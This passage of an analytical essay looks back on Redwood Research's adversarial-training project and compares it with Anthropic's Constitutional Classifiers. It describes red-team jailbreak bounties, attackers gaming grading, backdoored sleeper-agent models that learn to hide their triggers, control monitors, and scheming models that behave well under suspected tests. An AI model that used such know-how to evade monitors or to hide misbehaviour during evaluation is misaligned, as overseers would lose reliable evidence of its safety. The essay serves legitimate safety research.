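A commenter who had worked on the project accepted the comparison. They recalled Adversarial NLI and Dynabench as the main examples the team knew of at the time, and possibly the only ones. Hendrycks replied that the approach had been popular in 2019 and guessed that perhaps a hundred papers had used it before Redwood did. He gave the example of HellaSwag, a test of common sense whose makers chose wrong answers that would fool models. If his guess is roughly right, Redwood knew some of the relevant literature but missed most of it, which supports Omega. Hendrycks still thought the area had been underexplored and was happy that Redwood had investigated it.

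The same project member offered a small piece of evidence in Redwood's favour. They had defeated Dynabench's sentiment model by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed Redwood's tools to defeat the injury classifier. This suggests Redwood's system was harder to fool, but not that adversarial training was the reason, since even the baseline classifier took contractors an average of 20 minutes to fool without the tool. The conservative threshold is a likelier cause, because an attacker only has to switch a sentiment model from one answer to another. The comparison also comes from one person's informal attempts on two different tasks.

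Hendrycks's comparison is fairer to Redwood than the one with ImageNet, but it does not make success look more likely. Researchers can keep collecting adversarial text in rounds only because people keep finding sentences that fool the newest model. Someone who knew that literature well would have expected Redwood's contractors to keep fooling the classifier, as they did.

### Did it advance safety more than capability?

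Hendrycks also asked whether, if Redwood's project was exciting alignment research, similar work at Meta counted too, even though the people doing it were not motivated by the risk of human extinction. A commenter who supported Redwood's direction answered "Of course!" They said they were more enthusiastic than most effective altruists about ordinary robustness research, and thought other work of this kind had been about as helpful for alignment as Redwood's.

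Peter Hase, a researcher who studies language models, similarly observed in a separate discussion that academics had long worked on safe language generation, including how to keep models from producing text that could lead to physical harm. He thought their deeper motives might differ from Redwood's but saw a lot of common ground. The paper he linked as an example appeared in October 2022, months after Redwood's first report, so it could not have guided the project, though older work in the field might have.

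The commenter's answer seems right. An experiment gives the same evidence whatever the researchers are worried about. But Redwood's motives could affect which experiment it chose, for instance by leading it to pursue far more reliability than a commercial product would need.

The harder question was whether this kind of work improves safety more than it improves AI's general capability, which people in the field call differential progress. Hendrycks had seen no experiments showing that it does, except that defences against some automatic attacks did seem separable from general capability. He proposed treating it as reasonable evidence for a method if it improves safety and little else, and as evidence against the method if it also improves something closely tied to general capability. He thought interpretability had passed this test so far.

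The commenter was not persuaded that Redwood needed such evidence. They argued that future researchers will have to be good at finding where a model behaves badly and at knowing what they may have missed. More capable models will not obviously make people better at this, so people should practise. The commenter was sceptical of every experiment said to show differential progress, and thought the best guide was the common-sense idea that people tend to get better at what they practise. They also doubted that generic research speeds up AI enough to matter. Hendrycks answered that common sense is an unreliable guide to deep learning, where findings are often unintelligible even in hindsight. He said he still did not understand why some of his own methods worked.

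Nobody in the exchange applied Hendrycks's test to Redwood's own numbers, although it can be applied to them roughly. Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool but not detectably better on ordinary stories, which is the pattern Hendrycks asked for. But spotting injuries in fan fiction is a very narrow measure of capability, and if the classifier only learned to distrust oddly worded sentences, the gain in safety was small too.

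## How does the project look beside later robustness work?

Classifiers much like Redwood's now guard widely used language models. The best documented are the Constitutional Classifiers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic pays people to try to get past them. On Redwood's podcast, Shlegeris called the 2021 project "bizarrely similar" to recent work of this kind. He is right about the similarity, but Redwood's project seems to have contributed very little to the later work.

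### Influence

Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, who helped lead the Anthropic work, whether Redwood's paper had been useful. As Shlegeris and Greenblatt tell it, Perez answered that it had not been, or not very. Consistent with that answer, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, cite Redwood's later research and thank Shlegeris and Greenblatt for their advice, but do not cite the injury paper. Perez, Sam Bowman, Jared Kaplan and Jan Leike, who all co-wrote the Anthropic paper, knew of the injury paper, because Ziegler and colleagues thank them in it for reading drafts.

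Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's simpler methods had worked well enough that nobody needed Redwood's rewriting tool. Shlegeris thought that highlighting influential words might still have made Anthropic's attackers 10 or 20% better. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic's own staff time had probably limited the project more.

People who set research agendas still referred to the project. Posts that link to dmz's retrospective include "AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems", by the research organisation FAR AI, and a list of technical safety research that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, wanted to fund. These links are weak evidence of influence, since writers also link to work that did not change their plans.

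Redwood's later work on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it works against its developers, has a clearer record. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's models that take little compute, discusses a 2023 design in which Redwood combined weak but trusted models, a strong untrusted model and limited human checks. Shlegeris and Greenblatt trace that design to a meeting at which the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked what they would do if they had to align AI systems immediately, though it resembles the injury project, which also put a fast filter and a slow human check around a powerful system.

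### Redwood's filter and Anthropic's

Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes questions on these topics, then harmful and harmless answers. Software rewrites the results in other languages and styles, and another model invents attacks from descriptions of known ones. The developers largely know each text's label in advance because they specify whether it should be harmful, whereas Redwood had to pay people to label everything. Redwood also tried to train a language model to write attacks, but the results lacked variety and were often harmless passages that a classifier wrongly rejected.

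In both projects, attackers could submit any text. Redwood's contractors wrote both the prompt and the continuation, and watched the classifier's score change as they edited. Anthropic's attackers controlled only the prompt, so they also had to get a useful answer out of the guarded model. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could retry once after learning which of their answers had counted.

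The two teams also defined failure differently. Redwood counted a single injurious passage as a failure, whereas Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. In Anthropic's first large test, a method had to get the model to answer ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 183 people attacked the prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours, and none of their 113 reports met this standard.

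The prototype failed by Redwood's standard. It was defeated on even the most resistant question in four reports, and on the easiest in more than 30. Anthropic's more lenient test was reasonable because an amateur trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. That reason does not apply to the problem Redwood had in mind, where a single act could be catastrophic.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But no human attackers had targeted this version, so in early 2025 the evidence of resistance to people still came from the impractical prototype.

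Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the two together in one system, which appears in the last column here:

| | Redwood's final classifier | Anthropic's prototype | Cheaper 2025 version | 2026 production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Prompt and continuation | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Main training data | Stories and attacks labelled by people | Synthetic text and automated attacks | Synthetic text and automated attacks | Synthetic text |
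| Human attack | 26 minutes per success with the tool, 44 without | About 4,720 hours | None aimed at it | About 1,736 hours |
| Remaining failures | Contractors kept finding them | No universal jailbreak, but every question fell to someone | Under 5% of automated attacks succeeded | One method that answered more than five of eight questions |
| False refusals | About 25% of harmless continuations | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 points added | 0.05% of all traffic |
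| Running cost | 2 to 2.5 drafts per accepted sentence | No figure given | 23.7% more computing | 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead |

The compute needed to run Redwood's system depends on how many drafts its filter rejects. If it rejects 50 to 60%, the generator must write an average of two or more drafts for each sentence it keeps. A company answering millions of questions would need to discard far fewer.

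The 2026 system is clearly more practical, but the evidence that it is more robust than its predecessor is thin. Attackers found 13 serious methods in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, including four that got answers to every question. They found one serious method in 198,000 attempts on the new system. If the new system were no more robust than the old, a test of that length would still turn up one method or none about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the questions, the payments and the guarded model between tests. Redwood, too, had few failures to count when it tried to compare classifiers that had each missed two or three injuries.

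Paid attackers behaved similarly in both projects. Redwood's contractors settled for borderline injuries, and Anthropic's most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, by asking harmless-sounding questions or getting very long answers that earned points. In both projects, people with more skill or different habits then found more serious failures. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of their system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

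### What the filter can see

Redwood's classifier read the prompt and the continuation together. Anthropic at first used two classifiers, one for the user's message and one that saw only the model's answer, but later testing found weaknesses in this split. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer in light of the question, and attackers found serious failures about half as often. The new classifier was also larger than the previous answer classifier, so some of the gain may come from size.

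Unlike Redwood's system, the production system starts with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity as that model writes. The probe takes almost no compute to run, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that takes more. On recorded attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a separate language model trained for the job. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Reading the guarded model's own activity partly answers the worry that Redwood's small classifier could miss things only its larger generator could recognise.

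A filter can also fail because of mistakes in how it is set up or run. During the prototype's test, a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 further tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger lapse, in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Redwood measured only how often its classifier misjudged a passage, but mistakes like these matter just as much for a system that must never fail.

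### Removing a failure or recognising an attack

Redwood suspected that its classifier had learned to spot signs of its contractors' tool, and later research makes this more plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used adversarial training, attacking the models and training them not to misbehave under attack. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it passed the tests and kept the bad behaviour. The result resembles Redwood's example of a model that waits for evidence that the year is 2030. It shows that adversarial training can hide a failure, but because the researchers had planted the behaviour, it doesn't show how often this would happen in a model that had developed the failure by itself.

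Sharma and colleagues ran into a milder problem in preliminary experiments. When they trained a language model against successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers. dmz had recommended the opposite in 2022, arguing that Redwood should have made the generator itself the final product. dmz wanted an experiment that resembled alignment more closely, whereas Anthropic wanted a working safeguard, but Anthropic's experience still suggests that dmz's version would have been no easier.

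Training on a wider variety of attacks seems to help. Anthropic's classifiers generally became more robust as developers transformed the training text in more ways, and they blocked most kinds of attacks that were not in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data, and the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through. Redwood never had such a test, because its training and test rewrites came from the same tool.

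Old attacks are still an easier test than new ones. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one notorious technique in over 99% of cases. Redwood's final classifier also did well against old attacks, but contractors still got past it with new ones.

Redwood had put more hope in relaxed adversarial training. One practical version is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker directly disturbs the model's internal activity and the model learns to behave well anyway. Casper and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that this usually protected better against unfamiliar attacks than ordinary adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues doubted that such methods alone could match their classifiers against universal jailbreaks, but did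 not test this.

Redwood had used a distant relative of the technique, training all its classifiers, including the baseline, with slight automatic changes to the input. Its experiment therefore measured what training on human attacks added to a classifier that already had some protection. That protection may be one reason the baseline did so well. Redwood also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training for a while. Greenblatt, who took part, thinks the work was reasonable but says it "didn't go anywhere".

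### Larger models and longer reasoning

Ziegler and colleagues predicted that larger models would do substantially better but still leave researchers in "qualitatively the same situation". Both predictions have held up well. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that robustness rose consistently with size. For the classifiers that read users' messages, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also narrowed. Redwood's choice of a small model therefore probably limited its results. But much larger classifiers trained on far more varied data have kept failing under determined attack.

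Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence on Pope's suggestion that a model which thinks step by step might resist attacks. They compared their trained classifiers with a larger model that they had only instructed to reason before judging. The trained classifiers were more robust and cheaper to run, though the comparison somewhat favoured them because the researchers had tuned their thresholds on the same collection of attacks. They also thought OpenAI's research on giving a model more time to reason was promising, but warned that the extra reasoning could make answers slow and expensive.

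A more recent safeguard, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to simply asking the model, by having Claude assess each conversation just after it replies. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious. The assessments improve as the models do, and there is no separate classifier to retrain. But a 22% miss rate would be far too high for the kind of filter Redwood wanted, and Anthropic uses the method as one of several layers.

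Recent defences make attacks slower and more expensive, but attackers who adapt to them still get through, and automated attackers now do so better than people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a system that matches or exceeds all its bounty hunters combined. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), this system found worse failures than people in 23 of 24 biological tests and equalled them in the other. Developers can therefore run Nate Thomas's test, an attack aimed at the particular model being defended, much faster than Redwood could.

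### How Redwood looks back

Shlegeris now considers the project "quite unimpactful", although he thinks it anticipated later work in some ways. He says the team was conceptually confused in many ways. He explained that the first report sounded too positive because Redwood was competing with the newly founded Anthropic for staff and felt pressure to look strong and competent. Several people complained about the report, most helpfully Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Shlegeris regrets giving in to the pressure and thinks that high standards of honesty would have attracted the right people anyway.

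Shlegeris has also come to doubt how much can be proved by red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. In *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming* (2024), he considers models that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. Such a model would have good reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. This weakens part of Christiano's original case for the project, since staging opportunities for an AI to seize power works only if the AI cannot tell them from real ones.

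Shlegeris and Greenblatt both still see value in classifiers. Greenblatt is unsure how much more there is to gain from improving their robustness, but he wants someone to build very good datasets and train a general monitor to spot egregious safety violations by AI systems. He would like some of that work to go into making the monitor hard to fool, though he thinks other qualities may matter more.
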